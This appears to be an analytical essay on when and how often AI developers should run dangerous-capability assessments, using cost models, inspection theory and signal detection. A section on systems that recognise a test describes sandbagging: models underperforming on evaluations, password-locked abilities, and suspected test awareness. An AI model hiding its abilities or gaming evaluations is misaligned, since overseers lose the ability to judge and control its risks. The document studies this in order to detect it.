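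Bova and colleagues rule out false reports by assuming that a system always fails a test for a level of danger above its real ability. Under that assumption, the assessment would be worth $0.72 million at 2%, and the company should buy it. But the assumption is optimistic, because tests that use substitutes for the real harm can overestimate the danger.

### Where testing pays

For *p* up to 10%, the formula above simplifies to 36.25*p* − 0.25. This equals the price of 0.5 when *p* is about 2.1%, the lowest chance of a crossing at which the assessment is worth running. A warning signal can justify an assessment by raising the company's estimate of *p* above this level.

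Above 10%, the company would add safeguards without a test, so only a negative report can change its decision. A correct negative report saves $5 million in unneeded safeguards. A wrong one leads the company to leave out safeguards that would have saved it $45 million. In millions of dollars:

value = ((1 − *p*) × 0.95 × 5) − (*p* × 0.2 × 45) = 4.75 − 13.75*p*

This equals the price when *p* is about 31%. The next table gives the results for a range of probabilities, in millions of dollars.

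| Chance of a crossing | Expected loss if left alone | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the full assessment | Value minus the $0.5 million price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | Leave alone | 0.225 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 1 | Leave alone | 0.9 | 0.475 | −0.025 |
| 5% | 2.5 | Leave alone | 2.25 | 1.563 | 1.063 |
| 10% | 5 | Either | 4.5 | 3.375 | 2.875 |
| 20% | 10 | Add safeguards | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
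| 30% | 15 | Add safeguards | 3.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 40% | 20 | Add safeguards | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |

The assessment is worth most when the chance of a crossing is 10%, because safeguards then cost exactly as much as the expected loss. The company has no reason to prefer either action at that point, so either result would settle its choice. A positive report raises the chance of a crossing to 64%, and a negative one lowers it to 2.3%. Bickel proves that when the uncertain quantity follows a bell curve, imperfect information is worth the largest share of the value of perfect information if the decision maker is indifferent between the two actions. The same is true in this example, where the assessment is worth 53% as much as a perfect test at 2%, 75% at 10% and 18% at 30%.

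At 50%, the developer would be most unsure whether a crossing had happened, but the assessment would be worth nothing because safeguards would be the right choice whatever the result. The developer should therefore test when it is unsure what to do, which may not be when it is most unsure whether a crossing has happened.

The limits of 2.1% and 31% depend on all the invented figures. The table below changes one at a time and keeps the price of the assessment at $0.5 million.

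| Change to the example | Safeguards and expected loss cost the same at | The assessment pays between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.1% and 31% |
| A missed crossing costs $100 million | 5% | 1.0% and 18% |
| Safeguards cost $1 million | 2% | 1.4% and 4.2% |
| The assessment's hit rate is 0.36 | 10% | 4.6% and 13% |

The more harm a missed crossing would cause, the lower the probability at which the company should start testing, and the lower the probability at which it should skip the test and simply add safeguards. When safeguards are cheap, testing is worthwhile over only a narrow range of probabilities, because adding them costs little more than testing whether they are needed. The hit rate of 0.36 is roughly that of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues for detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A test that weak is worth running only when the company is already close to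 indifferent between adding safeguards and going without them.

### Adding safeguards without proof of a crossing

The upper limit exists because an imperfect test can miss a crossing, so some risk remains after a negative report. Suppose the chance of a crossing is 40%. After a negative report it is still 12%, which means an expected loss of about $6.2 million, so the company should add the $5 million safeguards even then. It would have paid for an assessment that could not change its decision. If the chance is between 31% and about 35%, a negative report would change the decision, but the average saving would be less than the price of the assessment.

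A developer that demanded strong evidence of a crossing before acting would wait much too long in this example. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians treated the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" instead of working out the consequences of their decisions. Judged by consequences, safeguards are the better choice here at any probability of a crossing above 31%, or above 10% if the developer can't get a test result. That could happen if it has suspended its cyber evaluations, as Anthropic did with its external ones in 2026.

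The time an assessment takes is another reason to act early. The calculation so far has assumed an immediate result. If the assessment takes two weeks and the company adds no safeguards in the meantime, a system that has crossed the threshold does about $5 million of harm. With that loss included, the assessment is worth its price only when the probability that the system has crossed the threshold is between about 2.3% and 24%.

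Anthropic faced this kind of decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy requires stronger safeguards, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, for any model that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied this standard to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it.

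Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers said that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It also noted that assessments take longer as a model gets closer to a threshold, so waiting for an answer would have taken longest when a crossing was most plausible. Anthropic did not add the safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less and which it judged was not near the threshold.

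Anthropic adds that its policy requires the stronger safeguards whenever the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Uncertainty therefore favours safeguards, as it does above the upper limit in the worked example. But the policy sets no probability for making that determination, and the company's stated reasons include neither an estimate of the chance of a crossing nor a price for the safeguards. Readers therefore cannot tell from those reasons whether a calculation like the one above would have led to the same decision.

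That calculation leaves out two of the reasons. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. If early practice makes later safeguards cheaper or more effective, acting early is worth more than in the example.

Anthropic also tried to keep the costs down. The main new safeguard for users was a set of classifiers, AI models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests and use extra computing power. It limited them at first to biological weapons and expected false positives to affect only a narrow range of requests. Cheaper safeguards are worth adding at a lower probability, as the table's $1 million case shows. The standard also included more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights,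 and these controls presumably cost more.

The company kept testing Claude Opus 4 after its release and said that it might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Such a test is worth less than one made before the safeguards go in, because the developer has already spent the money to build them. If removing the safeguards in the worked example would save $1 million in running costs, removal would make sense only if the chance that the model had crossed the threshold were below 2%. A negative report would lower an initial chance of 30% to about 8%, so the company would keep the safeguards whatever the test found.

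A test can still inform a different decision. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required a follow-up assessment alongside the move to ASL-3, to confirm that the model did not need even stronger safeguards. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need them. Once a developer has decided to add one level of safeguards, testing for the next level may be a better use of its evaluators' time.

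Since then, clear answers have come to look harder to get. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds but that it was still very unsure whether they had crossed them. By then its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily. If a model would pass a test on either side of the threshold, the result can't change the decision, so the test isn't worth running even if it is quick and easy to run.

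The company has handled a threshold for automating AI research in a similar way. Once a model crosses that threshold, the company's policy requires a written case about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but found that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. The company had committed at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report is due whatever the test results, so the precaution no longer depends on determining whether a model has crossed the threshold.

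### What the calculation leaves out

Tests may be useful even when they do not change the decision about safeguards. Bova and colleagues note that testers often also want to learn why systems are becoming more dangerous, predict new risks and study ways to reduce them. Neither their model nor the calculation above accounts for these aims.

Test results also inform people outside the company. Anthropic wrote that its uncertainty about whether models had crossed its thresholds left it with "a weak external case" for joint action across the industry. A clear result might have persuaded other developers or governments to act, even if Anthropic's own safeguards stayed the same. Bengio and colleagues argue that uncertainty about safety is holding back the adoption of AI. If so, a published assessment could also win customers.

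The objection is right, and it matters most near the limits. At a 2% chance of a crossing, the assessment's value for the safeguards decision is only $25,000 below its price, so a small additional benefit would justify it. At 0.5%, it has no value for that decision, and other benefits would have to be worth the full $500,000.

The company can estimate some of those benefits in the same way, by asking which other decisions the result would improve. For example, if the staff learned from one full assessment how to halve the monthly probe's false-alarm rate, the company would save about half of the $0.6 million a year it spends following up false alarms. The staff would probably learn much less from a tenth assessment of the same kind.

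Benefits to outsiders are harder to measure, and the developer receives few of them. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore run fewer tests than would be best for everyone. This gives governments and industry bodies a reason to share the cost of tests that inform the whole field, as the Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic organisations did for the laboratory trial. But somebody might learn from almost any test, so before a developer pays for one for that reason, it should be able to name who would use the result and what they might do differently.

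## How often to test when there is no signal

A developer that can estimate the chance of a crossing can use the limits of 2.1% and 31% to decide whether to run a full assessment. Without a warning sign, it can judge only by the time since the last assessment. A year after a perfect assessment found a system below the threshold, the chance that it has crossed is nearly 6% at the worked example's crossing rate of 0.5% a month. The developer therefore needs a *backstop interval*, the longest time it will allow between full assessments when nothing else prompts one.

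Engineers face the same problem with equipment that stands idle until an emergency. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* uses the example of a standby generator, which can fail without anyone noticing until the next test or power cut. Testing more often costs more money but shortens the time a broken generator goes unnoticed.

### The square-root rule

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the best-known model of this problem in 1963. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) lists its assumptions. Only an inspection can reveal a failure, and inspections are instantaneous, never wrong and harmless to the system. Each inspection has a fixed cost, and an undetected failure costs a fixed amount per unit of time. The best schedule minimizes the expected total cost up to the time an inspection finds the failure.

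For a learning system, the failure is a crossing. Let *C* be the price of a full assessment, *T* the number of months between assessments, *r* the crossing rate and *h* the delay harm. The developer spends *C*/*T* a month on assessments. A crossing is about equally likely at any time between two assessments, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, or *T*/2 months. The total is therefore:

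cost per month = *C*/*T* + *rhT*/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. If we multiply the two terms, *T* cancels out, so their product is the same for every interval. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which gives:

best *T* = √(2*C*/(*rh*))

In the worked example, *C* is $0.5 million, *r* is 0.005 and *h* is $10 million, so the best interval is √20 months, or about 4.5. The company would then spend $112,000 a month on assessments and expect another $112,000 a month in delay harm, for a total of $224,000 a month.

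The figure of half the interval is an approximation, which also appears in the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. Its chapter on inspection gives an exact condition for a constant failure rate, and in the worked example the exact answer is only about half a day shorter. According to the chapter, shops use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock, with the fixed cost of an order in place of the test and the cost of storage in place of the harm.

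The crossing rate of a learning system may change, for example after a large retraining run. To allow for this, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats checks as so frequent that they form a continuous flow. The best interval is then inversely proportional to the square root of the current failure rate, which here is the crossing rate. If retraining raised that rate from 0.5% to 2% a month, the best interval would halve to 2.2 months.

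A system that gradually approaches its threshold would also need more frequent tests over time. *Inspection Policies* gives an example for an item that wears out with age. The best schedule puts the first check after 206 units of time, the second 102 units later, and the third 85 units after that.

### What a wrong interval costs

The developer doesn't need to find the best interval exactly. If it chooses an interval *k* times as long as the best one, its total cost is (*k* + 1/*k*)/2 times the minimum. An interval twice or half as long as the best one therefore costs only 25% more. The table shows the effect on total cost in the worked example, in thousands of dollars a month.

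| Months between assessments | Assessments | Expected delay harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 525 |
| 2.2 | 224 | 56 | 280 |
| 4.5 | 112 | 112 | 224 |
| 6 | 83 | 150 | 233 |
| 8.9 | 56 | 224 | 280 |
| 12 | 42 | 300 | 342 |
| 24 | 21 | 600 | 621 |

Assessing every six months, as in the example, costs only 4% more than the best schedule. Complicated schedules also bring little benefit. Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal schedule for one kind of wear with three simplified ones and found that these cost at most half a percent more. They recommend using whichever is easiest to calculate.

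The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. If the true delay harm is a hundred times the developer's estimate, the best interval is a tenth of the one the developer calculated. The estimates for biological misuse ranged from about $0.7 million to $180 million a month for one company's system. With the example's other figures, the best interval is 17 months at the bottom of that range and about one month at the top.

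The developer could choose an interval between those extremes. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates*, a study of the shopkeeper's version of the formula, finds that the cost of not knowing the inputs grows only as the fourth root of the uncertainty. Here the top of the range of harm is about 257 times the bottom, and the fourth root of 257 is about four. An interval of 4.2 months would be about a quarter of the best length if the harm were at the bottom of the range, and about four times the best length if it were at the top. In either case the total cost would be 2.1 times the minimum for that level of harm.

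Testing too rarely is, however, the much more expensive error. The developer would waste about $67,000 a month on unnecessary tests at the bottom of the range, but lose more than $1 million a month by testing too rarely at the top. A developer that wants the lowest expected cost should therefore use the average of the possible values of *h*. If $0.7 million, $10 million and $180 million were equally likely, the average would be about $64 million and the best interval 1.8 months.

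### Assessments that miss a crossing by chance

The calculation so far assumes a perfect assessment, but the one in the worked example has a hit rate of 0.8. Suppose that each assessment has this chance of finding a crossing whatever the earlier ones found. With a hit rate of *q*, it takes 1/*q* assessments on average to find a crossing, or 1.25 in the example. The first comes half an interval after the crossing on average, and each further one adds a whole interval. The average delay is therefore *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2), and the best interval becomes:

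best *T* = √(*C*/(*rh*(1/*q* − 1/2)))

Kaio and Osaki reach the same result by a more general method. In the example, the average delay rises from half the interval to three-quarters, the best interval falls from 4.5 months to 3.7, and the total cost rises to $274,000 a month. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a hit rate of 0.36 for a doubling of the odds of success. A hit rate that low would shorten the best interval to 2.1 months and raise the total cost to $477,000 a month.

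False alarms, by contrast, lengthen the best interval. If 5% of assessments of a safe system give a false alarm, and each false alarm leads to $5 million of unneeded safeguards, the average cost of assessing a safe system rises by $250,000, or half. Misses also increase the average delay by half, so the two effects cancel and the best interval is again 4.5 months. But the total cost rises to $335,000 a month because the company pays for both kinds of error.

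The time an assessment takes affects the interval between tests much less. If each assessment takes two weeks and the system stays in use without extra safeguards, the additional harm from the delay averages about $25,000 a month, however often the company tests. In Kaio and Osaki's formula, a two-week test lengthens the example's interval by about 0.1%.

Testing may not be worthwhile if someone else would soon find the crossing anyway. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* develops a rule for this decision from the cost of an undetected failure and the chance that an inspection finds it. In the worked example, each extra month that crossings go unnoticed adds an average of $50,000 in harm per month of operation (the crossing rate times the delay harm). Regular assessments at $335,000 a month are therefore better than none if a crossing would otherwise stay hidden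 for more than about 6.7 months. An outside researcher might find it sooner, but it might also come to light through an attack.

### When every assessment misses the same thing

Testing more often makes up for missed capabilities only if a later assessment has a new chance of finding them. That is a reasonable assumption if the system failed a small number of tasks through bad luck. But if the testers used the wrong tools or left out the relevant ability altogether, the next assessment will fail for the same reason.

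Suppose the hit rate is 0.8 because the assessment always finds four out of five kinds of crossing and never finds the fifth. After four assessments, the chance that a crossing is still undiscovered is 20%, compared with 0.16% if misses were independent. The best interval is 5.0 months instead of 3.7, because the tests can only ever find 80% of crossings. So the developer can't work out how often to test from the hit rate alone.

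Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on standby equipment give a formula for how long a system is out of action. One term covers failures that appear between tests, and another covers existing defects "not interrogated during testing". More frequent tests reduce only the first term.

If the fifth kind of crossing stayed hidden for two years, it would add about $240,000 a month to the expected harm. The assessments and the delay harm from the other four kinds would total $200,000. A new test that caught half of the hidden crossings would save roughly $540,000 over a five-month interval, so it would be worth buying even if it cost slightly more than the whole existing assessment.

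Poor elicitation can cause the same weakness to recur across assessments. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with better software or more computing power may get better results from the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method affected results on some tasks much more than the model version did. If the same team uses the same tools in every assessment, it is likely to underestimate each version in the same way.

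Keeping the test procedure fixed makes results easier to compare but can hide progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power it may use during a task. A test with a fixed allowance may therefore miss that newer models make better use of extra computing power. The paper recommends reporting scores over a range of allowances. For a system that keeps learning, these scores would show whether it had become better at using extra computing power, which an attacker with time and money could also supply.

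### Systems that recognise a test

A model may also perform worse in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why it could happen in tests of dangerous abilities: a model that shows skill at biological or cyber attacks may face closer scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. A model with goals of its own may therefore have a reason to hide what it can do, though this doesn't show how often models do so.

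Experiments show that models can lower their scores on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises one in which researchers tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, then told them to aim for particular scores and compared the two sets of results. Models that were better at following instructions and reasoning were more prone to underperform in this way. Since the models were obeying an instruction, the experiment provides evidence about their ability to sandbag but little about whether they would do so unprompted.

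Developers have begun to treat this as a practical problem. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company also thinks models might underperform on dangerous-capability assessments, either on a person's instructions or by their own choice. Because its methods for measuring test awareness are imperfect, it plans to make tests more realistic and also to rely on evidence from monitoring models in use.

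The problem may already have affected published assessments. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, judged it plausible that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had often recognised the tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and that those tests had not brought out its full ability. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the model's sabotage abilities. Both are judgements about how weak the evidence is, and neither shows that a model deliberately hid a dangerous ability.

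Reading a model's reasoning only partly reveals whether it knows it is being tested. In other work, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in some runs and chose its main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention being tested. It warned that this was far from sufficient, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A system with stored memory might also keep notes on one assessment and use them to recognise the next. The developer could avoid this by testing a copy and deleting the copy's notes afterwards.

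If a system underperforms whenever it recognises an assessment, running the same assessment twice as often will find nothing new, so the developer needs a different kind of test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought back the hidden ability. The paper argues that because fine-tuning changes the model, it can reveal things that no behavioural test of the unchanged model could.

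One objection to this method is that fine-tuning might teach the ability instead of revealing it. This matters less for a system that keeps learning, because ordinary use might have the same effect as the brief training in the SEAL experiment. If a few demonstrations are enough to produce a hazardous ability, the developer would want to know either way.

A developer can check whether its assessments keep missing abilities by having a second team test the same system with a different method, without seeing the first team's results. If the second team regularly finds abilities that the first missed, the developer should spend more on the second team's method before shortening the interval between assessments.

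### A model in which repetition does not help

Bova and colleagues offer a way to calculate the effect of weak tests. They place dangers on a single scale from mild to severe. A system's true level on that scale rises as the system improves, and the chance of detecting each level depends on how well the tests cover it. The system's estimated level is the highest that any test detects. They assume that tests never detect a danger that isn't there.

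They also assume that a test that missed a danger once will keep missing it unless the evaluators change the test. New information comes only from new tests, or from existing tests for levels that the system has just reached. If the threshold is at level *a*, the system's true level is *b* and the detection rate at level *u* is *k*(*u*), the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is:

chance of a miss = exp(−∫ *k*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *a* to *b*

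The integral adds up the detection rates between the threshold and the system's true level. A miss becomes less likely if the tests in that range are better or if the system has gone further past the threshold. The formula does not include the number of times the developer runs the same tests.

In the simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With fairly weak but consistent tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 0.1. A constant detection rate of 0.5 gives about the same figure, since exp(−0.5 × 5) is 0.08. Bova and colleagues then cut the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests. Summed over the levels above the threshold, the detection rate falls from 2.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to 0.4.

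The same cut has much less effect on a second set of tests, whose detection rate up to level 6 is four times as high. Its chance of a miss is still only about 10%, because it finds most crossings while the system is just above the threshold. But if the threshold lies in the range the tests cover poorly, the chance of a miss is above 80% for both sets.

The simulation also shows that a developer that tracks only how quickly it discovers known crossings could mistake a decline in its testing for an improvement. With the weak but consistent tests, the average delay before discovery was 1.5 steps of AI progress. After the cut it fell to 1.27, because the average counts only the crossings that the tests found, and the tests no longer found many of the late ones.

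Bova and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real abilities don't fit on a single scale, and a repeated test sometimes detects an ability it missed before. Most assessments probably fall between this model and the one with independent misses. The model is still useful for dividing a budget, because it shows what a developer loses by repeating old tests without building harder ones. Bova and colleagues recommend spending on both tests near the system's current estimated level and tests for more severe dangers. Errors build up as systems improve if a developer tests only at the current level, and a developer that tests only at a distant threshold has no trend to warn it that the system is getting close.

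They also simulate what happens when competition drives down spending on new tests. For a while, the early tests give accurate estimates of danger. Then the systems outgrow the tests, and a large error appears just past the threshold. The good early results could mislead people into thinking they understand the danger.

### Who pays for the delay

So far the calculation has included all the harm from an undiscovered crossing, whoever suffers it. A developer that considers only its own share *s* of the harm replaces *h* with *sh* in the formula, which makes its best interval 1/√*s* times as long. If it bears 1% of the harm, it would choose an interval ten times too long. The next table shows the results for a perfect assessment in the worked example.

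| Developer's share of the harm | Interval it chooses | Total cost per month, including harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 months | $224,000 |
| 25% | 8.9 months | $280,000 |
| 10% | 14 months | $389,000 |
| 1% | 45 months | $1.13 million |

A developer that bears 1% of the harm from delay saves about $100,000 a month on assessments by testing every 45 months, but the harm rises by about $1 million a month, and other people bear 99% of it. The developer would choose a reasonable interval if it bore a quarter of the harm, since the total cost would then be only 25% above the minimum.

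Competition can widen the gap by making each assessment more expensive for the developer than for society. Suppose an assessment delays an improvement and the developer loses $2 million in sales to a rival. This raises the assessment's total cost to the developer to $2.5 million and lengthens its preferred interval by a further factor of 2.2. The public loses much less, because the rival gains most of the sales and its customers still get a product. A developer that bore 1% of the harm and paid this higher cost would test about once every eight years.

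Subsidies would help, but they would have to be large. The developer's interval between assessments depends on the price it pays for each one divided by its share of the harm. To get a developer with a 1% share to test every 4.5 months, someone else would have to pay 99% of the price.

Liability increases the share by making the developer compensate victims. The increase depends on how often victims would win in court and how much the developer could pay. Suppose the example's delay harm of $10 million a month comes from a 1% monthly chance of a $1 billion disaster. If the developer would lose half of the cases and could pay at most $200 million before going bankrupt, its expected payment would be $1 million a month, or 10% of the harm, and it would choose an interval of 14 months. If the law required insurance for the full $1 billion, the share would be 50% and the interval 6.3 months, as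 long as the insurer charged lower premiums for more frequent testing. With a flat premium, the insurance would remove the developer's reason to test.

A developer's incentive to test also depends on the liability rule. If it were liable only for dangers it knew about, it would have a reason not to test, because an assessment could create liability it would otherwise avoid. Under a negligence rule, it would be liable if it had taken less than reasonable care. If courts treated an assessment every 4.5 months as reasonable care, the developer could avoid liability by keeping to that schedule. It would probably do so even if it otherwise bore little of the harm, but it would have no legal reason to test more often.

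A regulator could also fine the developer for each month that a crossing went undiscovered. To raise the share from 1% to 100% in the example, the expected fine would have to be $9.9 million a month. If the regulator learned of only one delay in five, the fine itself would have to be about $50 million a month. Fines that large might discourage the developer from looking for crossings or reporting them, unless the regulator charged much less when the developer came forward.

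A fine for skipping a scheduled assessment could be far smaller. The developer saves at most $0.5 million by skipping one, so an expected fine of that amount would be enough to keep it on schedule. The regulator would only need to check whether the assessment had taken place, not estimate the harm or prove that a crossing had occurred. But the developer could comply by repeating the cheapest assessment that met the rule, even if it always missed the same kind of crossing. To prevent that, the regulator would also need to set standards for elicitation or have independent evaluators run some of the tests.

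## Choosing the cutoff for a warning signal, and living with false alarms

With a fixed interval, what the developer learns between assessments doesn't change when the next one happens. The company in the worked example also runs a cheap probe every month, and it could order a full assessment early if the score passes a cutoff. The company has to choose that cutoff. A low one wastes money on assessments of safe systems. The false alarms may also wear out the staff, who then do worse work when an alarm is real.

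### The curve behind a cutoff

Signal detection theory deals with how to choose a cutoff. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to pick out electronic signals, and David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in a 1966 textbook. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to any yes-or-no question that comes up repeatedly, such as whether a patient has cancer or an aircraft wing has a crack. Strong evidence is more common when the true answer is yes, but it sometimes appears when the answer is no, so any cutoff leads to some mistakes.

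Suppose the monthly probe gives a score out of 100. Systems below the capability threshold average 34 points, and systems that have crossed it average 66. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. A cutoff of 50 gives the hit rate of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 0.1 used in the worked example. Raising the cutoff to 60 lowers the hit rate to 0.68 and the false-alarm rate to 0.02, while lowering it to 40 raises them to 0.98 and 0.32.

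Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the cutoff is so strict that the trigger never fires, to the top right, where the trigger always fires. Changing the cutoff moves the developer along the curve, while a better probe has a higher curve.

A single pair of error rates therefore doesn't show how good a test is. Swets and colleagues compare two blood tests for HIV from the 1980s. One detected 95% of infections and gave false alarms for 17% of uninfected samples, while the other detected 92% and gave false alarms for 5%. The tests were about equally accurate, but their manufacturers had chosen different cutoffs.

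The area under the curve measures a probe's accuracy independently of the cutoff. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a system that has crossed than to one that hasn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The two HIV tests scored 0.97, and a statistical rule for predicting violence by people leaving psychiatric hospitals scored 0.82. The invented probe scores about 0.96, which may be optimistic, because predicting from a few automated tasks whether a system could help with a real attack seems closer to predicting violence than to testing blood.

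### How strong the signal must be

The *likelihood ratio* measures a signal's strength. It is the chance of seeing the signal if the system has crossed the dangerous-capability threshold, divided by the chance of seeing it if the system hasn't. To update the probability that the system has crossed, we convert it to odds (the chance that it has divided by the chance that it hasn't) and multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio.

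One month after a full assessment has correctly found the system below the threshold, the chance that it has since crossed is 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. By the value-of-information calculation, a new assessment is worth doing once that chance reaches about 2.1%, or odds of about 1 to 47. To trigger one, a warning signal must therefore multiply the odds by at least 199/47, or about 4.2. This means the signal must be at least 4.2 times as likely if the system has crossed the threshold as if it has not.

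The same answer comes from a general formula that Swets and colleagues credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954:

required likelihood ratio = odds against a crossing × (cost of a false alarm / gain from a true alarm)

In the example, a false alarm costs $0.75 million, which is $0.5 million for the assessment plus a 5% chance of spending $5 million on unneeded safeguards. A true alarm gains $35.5 million, which is an 80% chance of finding the crossing and saving $45 million, minus the $0.5 million for the assessment. The formula gives 199 × 0.75/35.5, which is again 4.2.

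The monthly probe gives an alarm for 90% of systems that have crossed and 10% of those that haven't, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 9, more than twice what the company needs. The next table shows what happens to 10,000 systems in that month.

| | Crossed | Still below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Alarms from the probe | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| Crossings reported by the full assessment | 36 | 50 | 86 |

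The company should follow up every alarm, even though only 45 of the 1,040 (4.3%) are real. Finding 36 crossings saves $1,620 million, while the assessments cost $520 million and false reports lead to another $249 million of unneeded safeguards. The net gain is about $851 million, or $85,000 for each system that month.

### Using the score instead of a yes or no

The likelihood ratio of 9 is an average over all scores of 50 or more. A score of exactly 50 is midway between the two groups' averages, so it is equally likely in either group and provides no evidence of a crossing. A score of 70 is 60 times as likely after a crossing as without one. If the company can see the score itself, it can do better by ignoring the weakest alarms.

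The best cutoff is the score whose own likelihood ratio equals the required 4.2, which is the point on the ROC curve where the slope is 4.2. Lowering the cutoff further adds false alarms that outweigh the benefit of the additional hits.

| Cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a score at the cutoff | Alarms that are real | Net gain that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 1.5% | −$61,000 |
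| 50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 4.3% | $85,000 |
| 57 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 4.2 | 10% | $111,000 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 7.8 | 15% | $107,000 |
| 70 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 60 | 49% | $65,000 |

With a cutoff of 57, the company misses more crossings than with a cutoff of 50, but it has a third as many false alarms and gains $26,000 more. The gain changes little between 57 and 60, so the company doesn't need to find the exact best cutoff. A cutoff of 40 is worse than having no probe.

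The probe's accuracy matters more than small changes in the cutoff. If the area under its curve were 0.82, as it is for the violence rule, the best cutoff would catch only about a third of crossings, and the net gain would fall to $28,000.

A very low score can also be evidence that a system has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that unexpectedly poor results on early indicators may call for more thorough testing, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. In the example, about 1% of systems below the threshold score under 5. If 5% of systems above it deliberately scored that low, such a score would have a likelihood ratio of about 5, enough to justify a full assessment. The assessment would need methods, such as fine-tuning, that work on a system trying to hide its ability.

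### Changing the cutoff with the circumstances

The required likelihood ratio depends on how common crossings are and how bad each kind of mistake is, so a cutoff that suits one system may be wrong for another. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue from signal detection theory that nobody can place a cutoff properly without information about the base rate, which here is the probability of a crossing as estimated before seeing the signal. The table shows the best cutoff for the invented probe as one figure changes at a time.

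| Change to the example | Required likelihood ratio | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 57 |
| Chance of a crossing is 0.1% | 21 | 65 |
| Chance of a crossing is 2%, for example after a large retraining run | 1.0 | 50 |
| A missed crossing costs $10 million | 43 | 68 |
| A missed crossing costs $100 million | 2.0 | 53 |

People often keep the same cutoff when circumstances change. The makers of the HIV tests chose their cutoffs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm meant throwing away a good pint. Doctors then used the same cutoffs to diagnose patients, for whom a false alarm is much worse. The cutoffs also stayed the same across groups with very different infection rates, from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to an estimated 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If mistakes were equally costly in every group, the required likelihood ratio would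 range from about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the clinic visitors. Swets and colleagues add that one drug company turned down an offer of software to help doctors choose a cutoff for their own situation.

In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) had already complained that few fields used these methods. Commercial weather forecasters were an exception and had used the 1954 formula since at least the mid-1970s.

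If nobody sets a cutoff, staff may each apply their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked more than 250 technicians to look for cracks using ultrasound or electrical displays. Technicians ranged from giving almost no false alarms to giving one for nearly every uncracked specimen. Skill varied greatly between bases and explained part of the difference, but Swets and colleagues also conclude that the Air Force had no control over where technicians set their cutoffs. Without a written rule, two evaluators who read the same probe results could similarly disagree about whether to order an assessment.

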